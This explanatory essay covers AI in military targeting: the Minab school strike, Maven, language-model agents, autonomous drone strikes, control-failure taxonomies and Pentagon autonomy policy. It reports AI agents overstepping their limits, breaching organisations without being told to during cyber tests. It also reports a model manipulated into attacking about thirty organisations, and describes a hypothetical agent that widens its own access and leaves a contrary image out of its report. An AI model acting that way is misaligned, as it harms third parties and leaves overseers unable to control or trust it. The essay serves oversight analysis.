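
### The school in Minab

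On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives an earlier count of at least 168 dead. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter.

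The Pentagon has not published the findings of its investigation. Lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April, according to Egypt Independent. On 19 May, the head of US Central Command, which conducted the strike, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, a Pentagon official said it was still ongoing. Unnamed sources said senior officials wanted to hold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, which also quoted the Pentagon official.

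Most public information about the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation, in which more than two dozen current and former officials described a series of preventable failures. American databases had listed the site as a military facility for years. Satellite images showed walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and brightly painted buildings in 2018. In 2019, an American analyst noticed changes but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Nobody updated the database after later reviews of the building. The school also had its own website, as Air Force Times notes.

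The Pentagon had cut the teams that map where civilians are and propose safer ways to attack. No member of those teams reviewed the site. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target, and the evidence so far supports only a partial answer.

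| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, and Washington has not disputed responsibility |
| The targeting database was out of date | Officials involved in the investigation, speaking anonymously |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | The same officials |
| Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself | No public evidence |
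| Claude proposed the school | No public evidence |

An early report seems to contradict the third row, because Semafor's sources in March blamed humans and not AI. Semafor noted that reviewers who had only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. The accounts are consistent if people relied on the software for a check that it was not performing. That would be an error of omission, in which people took the lack of a warning as a sign that the entry was sound.

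The Free Press Journal reports that Palantir denied being responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and said that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the data, but said that users can come to expect more of a system than its contract promises. Staff could then assume that Maven had checked the intelligence, while Palantir assumed that the staff had checked it themselves.

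A few minutes with a recent satellite image or an internet search might have been enough to save the school. More time alone would not necessarily have saved it, because a reviewer who spent an hour rereading the same database entry would still have found a military facility. The speed of the campaign probably did its harm by making reviewers less likely to check sources outside the system.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

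### The case that software improves the checking

Supporters of these tools can draw a different lesson from Minab. The warning existed in 2019, but a connection between two databases failed, and software is good at making such connections. It can check the date of every image behind a thousand targets and flag each entry that an analyst has questioned. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and look for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the functions told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies.

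People working without a machine's help also make terrible mistakes. A program that compared the crew's reports with the ship's data might have kept the Vincennes from shooting down an airliner. Palantir claims more generally that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

Experiments offer some evidence that the software plans well, but not that it protects civilians. In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which battle managers and software solved the same simulated problems. According to the Air Force's own summary of one round, 97% of the best program's plans were viable and tactically valid, against 48% of those that people produced. The comparison is between the best program and people in general. It also concerns only the plan of attack, and a valid plan can still have a school as its target.

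Adding an automatic check can also lead people to check less themselves. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets rest on outdated intelligence and that human reviewers catch half of them, leaving 5. A new function that catches 80% would leave 1 if the reviewers kept working as before, and 2 if they stopped looking for old intelligence altogether, which is still fewer than 5. But if the function caught only 40% and the reviewers stopped looking, 6 would get through, more than before. The software has to catch more errors than people stop catching when they start to trust it, and an announcement that it has found some anomalies does not show that it does.

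### Data that would settle it

Outsiders first need to know which strikes used the software. A researcher could then compare strikes under the same rules in the same months, which Airwars could not do in Somalia. Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% in the share of strikes that harm civilians would take about 200 strikes with the software and 200 without. The United States carried out about 1,000 strikes in a single day in Iran, so there are enough to compare. But investigating the results of each strike is slow, and commanders may use the software for harder or easier targets than those they strike without it, which would bias the comparison.

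In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) set out what members should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and protections against civilian harm. The most useful answers would be numbers that Maven may already be able to record, such as how long each proposal stayed open, how often reviewers opened the original imagery and how many proposals they refused. A low refusal rate alone would prove little, since it could result from excellent software or inattentive reviewers.

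Planted errors can help show whether reviewers are deciding or merely approving. Airports already insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of harmless bags and record whether screeners notice. A headquarters could do the same in exercises, using false targets that the system cancels as soon as somebody accepts them. At 1,000 proposals a day, replacing 2% with false ones would provide 200 tests in ten days, enough to measure the reviewers' catch rate to within about seven percentage points. Some of the false targets should be based on outdated intelligence, because testing only with lookalikes, such as buses that resemble trucks, would have missed the failure at Minab.

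A force could choose 5% of its approved real targets at random and give each a slow, independent review with fresh imagery before the strike. If it approved 1,000 targets a day, 50 would get this review. At half an hour each, that is 25 hours of work, or about three people on eight-hour shifts. The share these reviewers rejected would estimate the share of approved targets that are bad.

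## What changes when the machine is a language-model agent?

A reviewer who doubts one of Maven's proposals can usually trace how the software produced it, because people specified in advance which feeds the software reads and what it does with them. A language-model agent is a system built on a large language model that plans steps and uses other software tools to pursue a stated goal. Each time an operator types an order in ordinary English, the agent itself chooses which sensors to use, which databases to search and when to ask the operator a question. This makes it more flexible than earlier automation, but the operator may not know which systems the agent has accessed to carry out the order.

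### From fixed rules to a loop

An Aegis crew that wants a missile to launch automatically has to write down the conditions, and the computer then applies them the same way every time. Miller's Playbook gave operators more freedom, but it could only run plays that people had modelled beforehand.

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads the order and the available information about the situation, then chooses a step, such as searching a database or moving a camera. Other software carries out the step and returns the result, and the model chooses the next one. The loop ends when the model judges that it has reached the goal. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) gives the example of a commander who learns during an operation that a hostage may be on one of several trucks. Older software could not have acted on an order to find the right truck unless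 somebody had foreseen that order and written code for it. An agent could compare the camera feeds, detect a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes, and identify the most likely truck.

Agents can also reconcile data that disagree. If a radar gives a vehicle's speed as 45 miles per hour and a camera gives 38, a conventional program needs a rule for that pair of sensors to tell whether they detected one vehicle or two. An agent might infer from the delay and the viewing angle that there was only one. But a language model's output is partly random, so the agent may treat the same two readings differently another time.

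### "Watch this road and report launchers"

Suppose the pilot of the example aircraft gives an agent this order. The table follows it through one possible sequence of steps.

| | What the agent does | Access it uses | How the scope widens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interprets "launchers" as any vehicle that could carry missiles | None | Covered lorries now count |
| 2 | Plans to sweep the road, check old sightings and examine anything odd | None | The plan includes farm tracks |
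| 3 | Sweeps the camera and marks a long object beside a farm | Camera, detection | The camera stays on the farmyard |
| 4 | Looks up earlier sightings nearby | Sightings database | The search goes back a year |
| 5 | Uses the radar because a net covers the object | Radar | The signal gives away the aircraft |
| 6 | Asks a second agent who uses the farm | Phone records, through the second agent | The first agent never had this access |
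| 7 | Stores a note that the farm is suspicious | Its own memory | Tomorrow's watch starts at the farm |
| 8 | Reports a probable launcher | The pilot's screen | The report omits a picture that suggests a hay trailer |

The pilot asked the agent to watch a road, and it ended up investigating a farm. Each step follows sensibly from the one before, so it isn't obvious where the agent should have stopped. A pilot who sees only the last line would have no reason to ask about the phone records.

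The fifth step is close to a product that the software company Scale AI is developing. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) describes agents that respond to an anomaly on a crude sensor by instantly tasking a better one. On the example aircraft, using the radar over the road requires the pilot's consent, so a working lock would stop the agent from using it without that consent. The database search and the request to the second agent use none of the aircraft's nine functions, so the pilot's permission table would not block them.

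An agent authorised to read several databases can effectively widen its access by combining them to reveal information that none contains alone. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom describes a hypothetical organisation that lets an AI system read maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments, each properly protected. Someone asks which units will probably struggle over the next 60 days, and the system produces a list of military weaknesses that no single document contained. An agent that can read ten databases can combine two or more of them in 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 ways, although each owner has approved access to only one database.

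### What the Pentagon is fielding

On 25 June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds. The Pentagon's digital and AI office runs the project with three regional commands, using software from Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. The first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Units are meant to share the network's agents rather than each build their own.

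The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promises testing and oversight throughout development. The Pentagon's January strategy, which Davidovic quotes, describes the same project as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Both descriptions can be true if people approve every target and agents do the work before and after, but "select" then has a narrow meaning. If the agents found 400 possible launchers overnight and showed a commander the five most promising, they would have ruled out 395 before the commander chose any.

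An anonymous defence intelligence official said that monitoring how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible (Defense One's article on the launch, republished by Washington Technology as *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026). The official was not directly involved in Agent Network and was talking about a department in which many offices are deploying agents and staff can build their own.

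A rough calculation suggests that the difficulty of tracking agents depends on what tracking involves. In testimony to Congress in May, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, spoke of extending AI to more than three million users. If one in a hundred built an agent, there would be about 30,000 agents. Spending ten minutes a month on each would take 5,000 hours a month, the full working time of about 31 people. The Pentagon could easily afford those staff. They could keep a list of agents, their owners and their access, but would not have time to check what an agent did in thousands of separate steps.

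A list of agents also requires agreement about what counts as one, because an office that calls its agent a "workflow" might never register it. *Lost in Definition*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that industry is writing most of the definition of an agent, and that inconsistent definitions weaken purchasing, testing and oversight.

The number of agents can grow quickly in wartime. Specialists at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 tools in the first two weeks of the war with Iran, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). They connected the tools inside Maven, using a Palantir product that coordinates agents, and had to deliver each prototype within 24 hours. The figures come from one official, and the tools described handled logistics and diplomatic cables, not targets. About half are still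 in use. The command would need to revoke any access the others still have to its data, a step that is easy to forget once nobody uses them.

Army Cyber Command has moved more gradually. It began building agents in April 2026 for a few roles, such as data engineer, and has since planned an entire defensive team of agents. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that a person still checks all the agents' work and that his staff decide task by task what agents may do alone (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). The Army is also seeking agents that can attack enemy networks "with minimal human oversight", according to documents described in Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). Operators could set in advance what the agents attack and where, but experts warned that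 an agent might pass through civilian networks on the way. Nobody outside the programme knows whether it has produced a working tool.

### Scout AI's demonstration

Officially, Agent Network only gives advice. The American start-up Scout AI has demonstrated agents that carry an attack through to detonation. In a test in central California, someone entered a command into its Fury Orchestrator, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) planned the mission. It assigned tasks to models about a tenth of that size on a ground vehicle and on drones, and these sent commands to the software that drives and flies the machines. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, one of which destroyed an unarmed truck with an explosive charge. TechSpot reports that this happened "without real-time human intervention".

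In its February 2026 announcement, Scout AI (2026) described a larger human role, saying that the software submits its plan to the commander for approval and keeps an operator "in the loop for supervision". Two months later, when announcing $100 million in new funding, the company said it had shown a "fully autonomous" strike mission executed by agents, apparently the same demonstration.

These accounts are compatible if a commander approved the plan but nobody approved the final attack. In that case, the plan was under management by consent and the explosion was, at most, under management by exception. It is unclear whether anyone could have stopped the drone in its last seconds.

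Approving a plan also gives a commander less control when the agent can change the plan afterwards. Scout AI says that Fury adjusts its plan as the situation develops, and that it redirected other machines when one drone identified the truck. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* gives the example of an order to "find the red vehicle", for which Fury might send out extra drones as scouts. A commander who had approved a search by two drones could then be responsible for one that used five.

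The order in the test also went through at least three translations: from the commander to the large model, from the large model to the smaller models, and from the smaller models to the machines' controls. If each translation preserved the meaning 98% of the time, the whole chain would preserve it about 94% of the time (0.98³). Approval at the top can catch only errors made in the first translation.

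One staged attack on a truck does not show how often the system would pick the right vehicle on a busy street. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told reporters it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably. Scout AI itself expected the system to need at least another year of development before it was ready for use. By April the company had booked $11 million in Pentagon contracts in its first year.

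### Who shapes the picture?

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that final human approval cannot make such agents acceptable. She starts from a standard that governments already discuss at the United Nations, "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over the use of force. People disagree about what this requires, so she proposes that, at a minimum, human judgment must be part of the explanation of why one target was hit and not another.

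She then finds that two main factors usually explain a strike, the commander's intention and the data that identified the target. Both pass through an agent that combines data and manages a battle. The agent breaks the commander's intention into smaller goals and rearranges them when conditions change. It also chooses what to look at, how much confidence is enough and when to involve a person, and its memory of earlier events alters those choices. In the road example, the pilot's approval of a strike on the farm would explain little, because the report had left out the picture of the hay trailer.

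Davidovic compares the human approver to a prosecutor. A police officer gives the prosecutor evidence against a suspect but withholds a video that proves an alibi, and the prosecutor brings a charge in good faith. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the suspect was wrongly charged mainly because the officer withheld the video.

She considers three objections. The first is that people exercise judgment earlier, when they build and test an agent. She replies that the agent's changing goals and memory put the outcome too far from anything they intended. The second is that people could supervise the agent in real time, but they would need another AI to keep up with it, and so would be judging that AI's report on the agent. The third is that a human could make the final decision, but that human would be in the same position as the prosecutor.

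Defenders can also reply that commanders have always decided on the basis of what their staff chose to show them, and few would say that a general who relies on an intelligence officer exercises no judgment. That case meets Davidovic's minimum because the officer's judgment is human too. But the commander's view of the evidence may be equally narrow whether an officer or an agent selects it. The objection is then less about the commander than about losing someone lower down who can be questioned and held to account.

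A defender could also argue that the commander need not accept the agent's selection. Someone could open the original imagery, or a second team could look for evidence against the target without seeing the agent's report. Either check would put human judgment back into the explanation, but would use some of the time the agent saved. The strike on the school in Minab complicates both sides' arguments. An outdated database did much to explain it, and there is no public evidence that an agent chose the target, so poor filtering of evidence predates agents. But a person's final approval did not prevent the strike.

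Researchers could test this disagreement by giving officers a set of simulated cases and changing either the officer or the evidence that the agent selects. If changing the officer altered 5 decisions in 100 and changing the selection altered 40, Davidovic would be largely right about that system. If the numbers were reversed, the decisions would depend mostly on the officers' judgment.

Nobody has published such a test. Her paper is a philosophical argument that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in April 2026. Her main example is Lattice, Anduril's command software, though she acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a language-model agent at its core. The example still matters because Lattice underlies an Army command system that Anduril will expand under a contract worth up to $1.8 billion (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

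Davidovic thinks a ban on these agents is unrealistic. She wants governments to stop treating human sign-off as the main safeguard where it has little effect, and to put more effort into testing and into controls that a language model does not interpret. Her argument covers agents that combine data or manage battles in lethal operations. She accepts that human control can still reduce the risks of other systems, such as image-recognition software on a one-way attack drone.

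### Six ways to lose control

Davidovic is concerned with agents that may be working as intended. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) lists six ways people can lose control of an agent. The examples here apply them to the watch on the road.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the person who gave it | "Launchers" comes to include lorries |
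| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but behaves much as before | Told to ignore the farm, it watches the lane beside it |
| Belief resistance | The agent's own evidence outweighs what the operator tells it | It keeps reporting the trailer as a launcher |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small permitted steps add up to something nobody can undo | Its radar signals reveal the whole operation |
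| State divergence | The operator's idea of what the agent is doing goes out of date | The pilot thinks it is still watching the road |
| Cascade severance | Agents react to one another's odd behaviour until people lose control of the group | Several drones stop accepting a shared correction |

Sahoo argues that most of these have no counterpart in traditional automation. That seems too strong for the first, since in Hawley's account a Patriot battery also turned an order to prepare into a launch. The difference is that Patriot's rule for "ready" was fixed, and anyone could have looked it up. State divergence, which Sahoo treats as partly new, closely resembles mode confusion. Correction absorption is the most distinctive of the six, because an older machine either obeyed a command or visibly failed to.

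Sahoo proposes to measure how fully an agent follows a correction by dividing the change in its behaviour by the change the operator wanted. In an invented scenario, an enemy feeds false data to eight surveillance drones, and the commander tells them to disregard the target that the data suggests. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from that target, which gives a ratio of 0.4. A separate budget, set by the commander, limits irreversible acts. Each action uses up part of the budget, and the agent must stop for new approval when it runs out.

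The overall control score is the lowest of six scores, one for each failure. When it falls below 0.6, the drones may take only reversible actions. In the scenario, the six scores after the failed correction are 0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80 and 1.00, so the overall score is 0.58. It would still be 0.58 if the score for corrections, 0.67, had been perfect and the others unchanged. Sahoo nevertheless presents it as reflecting the combined effect of the drone's false belief and its poor response to the correction. A commander watching only the overall score would not learn that a drone had stopped responding properly. Several of the inputs are also hard to measure, including how far an agent's understanding differs from what the operator meant.

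### Do current models stay within their scope?

Agents have already gone well beyond what people asked of them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of their cyber skills. Nobody had told them to attack the company. Help Net Security reports that agents also broke into Australian government computers without being told to attack.

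Anthropic disclosed in the same month that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the evaluations were misconfigured. Part of the fault therefore lay with the limits people had set. An armed force faces the same risk, because it will also misconfigure things.

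These incidents show that capable agents can act outside their assigned scope, but not how often they do. The tests required hacking skills, which an agent watching a road may never use. The incidents are most relevant to agents with broad network access, such as those that scan intelligence systems for commanders.

An enemy can also convince a model that it is authorised to do more than it is. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli describes an intrusion, disclosed in November 2025, in which state-linked attackers convinced a model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of attacking about thirty organisations. Its judgement of what it was permitted to do gave no protection, because the attackers had manipulated that judgement.

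The Army's experience has been better so far. Eubank said in October that none of Army Cyber Command's agents "have strayed to this point", according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. He credited a tight framework of limits. His statement would be more informative with a count of the tasks the agents had completed. If they had completed 1,000 without departing from the limits, the true rate of departures could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 15 a day at 5,000 tasks a day. The record would also include only the departures that somebody noticed. The Army also intends to loosen the limits step by step.

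### Giving an agent less

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires, for only as long as the task lasts. For the watch on the road, the agent would get the camera, the detection software and read-only use of recent sightings within a kilometre of the road, and its access would end with the watch. These limits would stop the agent from searching year-old sightings, using the radar or requesting phone records, but not from counting lorries as launchers, keeping the camera on the farmyard or leaving a picture out of its report. Ending access automatically would also help Transportation Command with the tools that nobody there uses any more.

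An agent is attractive mainly because it can deal with needs nobody foresaw, and restricting its access limits that ability. If the object by the farm is a launcher under a net, an agent without radar access has to ask the pilot, who may be busy. Army Cyber Command applies a version of this principle. Eubank says his staff treat each agent like a new human operator with limited permissions. This is experience in service, but without published results it doesn't yet show how well the principle works.

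An agent also needs its own account, with its own permissions. If it borrows an analyst's login, its searches will be logged as the analyst's, and it will have all the analyst's access. Separate accounts also allow a rule that an agent working for another may use only the access both have. If the first agent may read camera images and sightings, and the second may read sightings and phone records, the second could read only sightings while working for the first. According to ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption* (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency is adopting a common standard for connecting AI to outside systems, but its AI chief says more work is needed on how agents should deal with one another.

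Logs show what each agent did with its access. *Agentic AI and the "Human-in-the-Loop" Luxury in Modern Defense*, a column in The Cipher Brief, urges the Pentagon to require software to record why it chose one course of action over another. Those recorded reasons would be weaker evidence than a log of actions, because a language model can give a plausible explanation that had little to do with its choice. An agent making 300 small decisions a minute would generate 144,000 entries in an eight-hour shift. After a bad strike, investigators could search the entries for everything concerning a particular farm, but nobody could read them all as they arrived.

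### A check the agent cannot argue with

Oktenli wants a separate mechanism to allow or block an agent's actions as it attempts them. When the agent sends a command to switch on the radar, the mechanism checks the current permissions and blocks the command if the radar is barred. The agent's reasons do not affect the check, so an enemy who deceives the model gains nothing unless the mechanism can be deceived too. Oktenli suggests anchoring the mechanism in hardware that the AI does not control. Sahoo and Davidovic also want some controls that the model cannot reinterpret.

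Scout AI says that Fury, the system that interprets the orders, also enforces limits such as who may authorise what. But Fury sends instructions to vehicles without changing their flight controllers, so a military customer could put an independent check between Fury and the controllers.

Oktenli points out that a series of harmless actions can add up to a harmful one, which the permission check will miss if it examines each action separately. In the farm investigation, for example, the camera movement, the search and the note in memory could each be permitted. A running limit such as Sahoo's budget would help if designers could score the actions sensibly. A permission check also cannot establish whether an apparent launcher is really a hay trailer, so it does little about the selection of evidence that concerns Davidovic.

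None of the three describes a trial of the idea with a real agent. Shihab and colleagues' simulation tested when a machine's permissions should change, not whether an agent could get round them. A basic trial would be inexpensive. Testers could give agents a goal that is easier to reach with data they are barred from using, then count how many attempts the check stops and how many reach the data by another route, such as through a second agent.

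### More people as the stakes rise

The last proposal, from Oktenli, is to match human involvement to the harm an action could do. Army Cyber Command sorts its agents' tasks in much the same way.

The stakes of an early step are hard to judge. Looking up old sightings is harmless in itself, and most schemes would let an agent do it freely, but if the result leads the agent to relabel a trailer as a "probable launcher", that search may matter more than any later step. It would be safer to base the level of checking on how a result will be used. The agent could run the search unsupervised when choosing where to point a camera next, but an analyst would have to review the result before it went into a proposal to strike.

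Urgency, by contrast, can be a reason to involve fewer people. Paul and colleagues, who tested AI recommendations in their Rafale simulator, say their system may let the AI take control directly in critical situations that leave a person too little time to choose. Stakes and urgency often rise together, as when a ship is under missile attack. A rule that brings in more people as the stakes rise will then conflict with one that removes them as time runs out, so a commander must decide beforehand which rule the machine will follow.

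## Who sets the limits: governments, commanders or suppliers?

A commander can decide beforehand when a machine may act alone, but only within limits that others set. Defence ministries decide which weapons the commander gets and what those weapons may do by themselves. The law of war binds everyone who plans an attack. Suppliers' terms also matter now that armed forces use language models from commercial companies. In 2026 the American government and Anthropic went to court over those terms.

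### The Pentagon's rule on autonomy

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. An officer might exercise judgment by approving a single shot, or by choosing an area and a type of target an hour before launch, so a weapon that fires by itself can comply.

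The requirements for interfaces are more specific. An interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by clearly showing which actions they perform and which the system performs. It must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. A Patriot display built to this standard should have shown the tactical director in 2003 that he would ready a launcher but the software would fire it. The text does not require a screen to show how long an operator has left to abort.

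A weapon that cannot keep to its limits must end the engagement or get more input, and this duty matters most when the link fails. An aircraft without a link cannot ask for input, so it has to end the engagement. If the pilot's consent lasts 60 seconds and the aircraft comes into range after 70, it should not attack the truck, even if its camera has a clear view.

These rules allow for some mistakes. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets.

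### Which weapons need approval from the top

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The table shows how these rules apply to several systems.

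| System | Covered by the directive? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The example aircraft, if it can release missiles only after consent | Yes | No |
| The same aircraft, if it also has a mode that fires unless vetoed | Yes | Yes |
| A ship's gun that shoots down missiles automatically under supervision | Yes | No |
| Agents that attack computer networks | No | No |
| Software that only recommends targets | Apparently not, as it is not itself a weapon | No |

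The ship's gun is exempt from senior review, as are other supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and staffed bases against sudden or mass attacks. The exemption covers only weapons meant for use against equipment, such as incoming missiles. Patriot's automatic missile mode seems to qualify. Because the exemption depends on the intended target, it does not protect an aircraft that the software mistakes for a missile, as happened in 2003.

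The last row leaves a large gap, because software like Maven can influence an attack without being a weapon under the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. A definition that broad might also cover ordinary planning tools. It could instead cover only software where an error could change what a weapon hits and nobody later in the process is likely to notice. The outdated database behind the strike on the school in Minab would have met that test.

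The directive also bars commanders from modifying a weapon, or using it in a way that would require senior review, without specific approval. A commander who is short of pilots therefore can't switch missile release on the example aircraft from "after consent" to "unless vetoed" if the Pentagon approved the aircraft only as a semi-autonomous weapon. The commander can still choose the area, the time limit and the targets. If there is an urgent military need, senior officials may ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review, but the waiver does not cover the rules on interfaces.

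After a weapon enters service, the Pentagon's test director can require tests of each new operating state. If the ways the weapon moves between states change, the director can sometimes require tests of the whole system. The example aircraft's 262,144 combinations of settings allow nearly 69 billion switches from one to another (262,144 × 262,143), too many for anyone to test. Five fixed modes allow only 20 (5 × 4). The testing rule therefore gives designers a reason to offer few modes, which should also help pilots remember which one they are in.

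Human Rights Watch (2023) said the Pentagon took its procedures seriously but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense found the 2023 version helpful because it clarified the approval process, though it added no major new limits on developing such weapons. The two assessments differ mainly over whether a good approval process is enough.

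### A revision and an unpublished doctrine

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires an annual review. It requires the Pentagon to respect the chain of command but does not specify how much human judgment the new text should demand. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. No revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide.

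The 2023 text lets an operator select a specific group of targets, but a general class or a model of tank does not count as a specific group. An aircraft is therefore semi-autonomous if the pilot consents to an attack on the four trucks now parked at the bridge, but autonomous if the pilot consents to an attack on any truck of that model along the road. Deleting the sentence that excludes classes could exempt the second kind of attack from senior review without any change to the aircraft. Just Security argued in July that the definitions need an update but not an overhaul.

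The Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, forecasts AI initiating actions while people monitor. According to Bloomberg's account, published by NDTV, the doctrine also calls exclusive reliance on AI a serious moral and legal problem that requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but provides none. It warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix adds that automation is no replacement for human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use.

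A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision took several years of work and that its new material on reducing harm to civilians was a key change alongside the chapter on AI.

The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions is about current practice, while the chapter is about the future, so both can be accurate. However, the directive permits autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon could abandon the practice without breaking its own rule. Outsiders would also struggle to follow any change in the doctrine, because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

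The Pentagon is also speeding up approvals. On 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and that services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo does not change the rules on using these weapons.

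Ten days may be enough for a jammer that another service has already tested. A weapon with updated recognition software is a harder case, because someone must decide whether the update is a material change, and an official who fears causing delay has a reason to say it isn't. Two days after signing the memo, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports. Its job is to build autonomous systems and provide them to the rest of the military.

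### What Congress requires

Because the directive is Pentagon policy, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Lawmakers have mostly asked to be kept informed. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act requires the department to report regularly, until the end of 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The 2026 act also requires it to notify Congress of waivers.

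Because of these laws, the committees should learn of a revised directive even if the public does not. They can then question officials or attach conditions to the next year's funding. But the laws don't set a minimum role for a person in an attack. The five-second minimum that the advocacy group ARI proposes would set one, at least for some weapons.

### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

The British defence ministry's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the US Defense Department's "appropriate levels of human judgment", this wording does not specify when a person must be involved. The ministry's 2024 AI rules, JSP 936, require each part of the organisation to name a senior officer responsible for using AI properly.

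In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for military AI. One, governability, requires people to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The American directive contains a nearly identical principle. But each ally decides for itself what the principle requires of a particular weapon, so their limits can differ. Suppose an American crew hands the example aircraft to a British crew while missile release is set to "unless vetoed". NATO's messages can transfer control in seconds, but British rules might not allow the new crew to use that setting. The two forces would have to settle this before the flight.

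States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Their current mandate gave negotiators until a review conference in November 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. Many states favour banning autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulating other autonomous weapons, with limits on targets, area and duration. An engagement envelope consists of the same kinds of limits.

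In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons, with 166 states voting for it and three against. NDTV notes that Secretary-General António Guterres wants a ban and has called such weapons "morally repugnant".

A ban would be hard to enforce when one software setting can make an aircraft autonomous. Inspectors would learn more from regularly checking mission logs than from counting airframes, though few armed forces would want to show their logs to a rival.

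### Verifying a target that has not appeared yet

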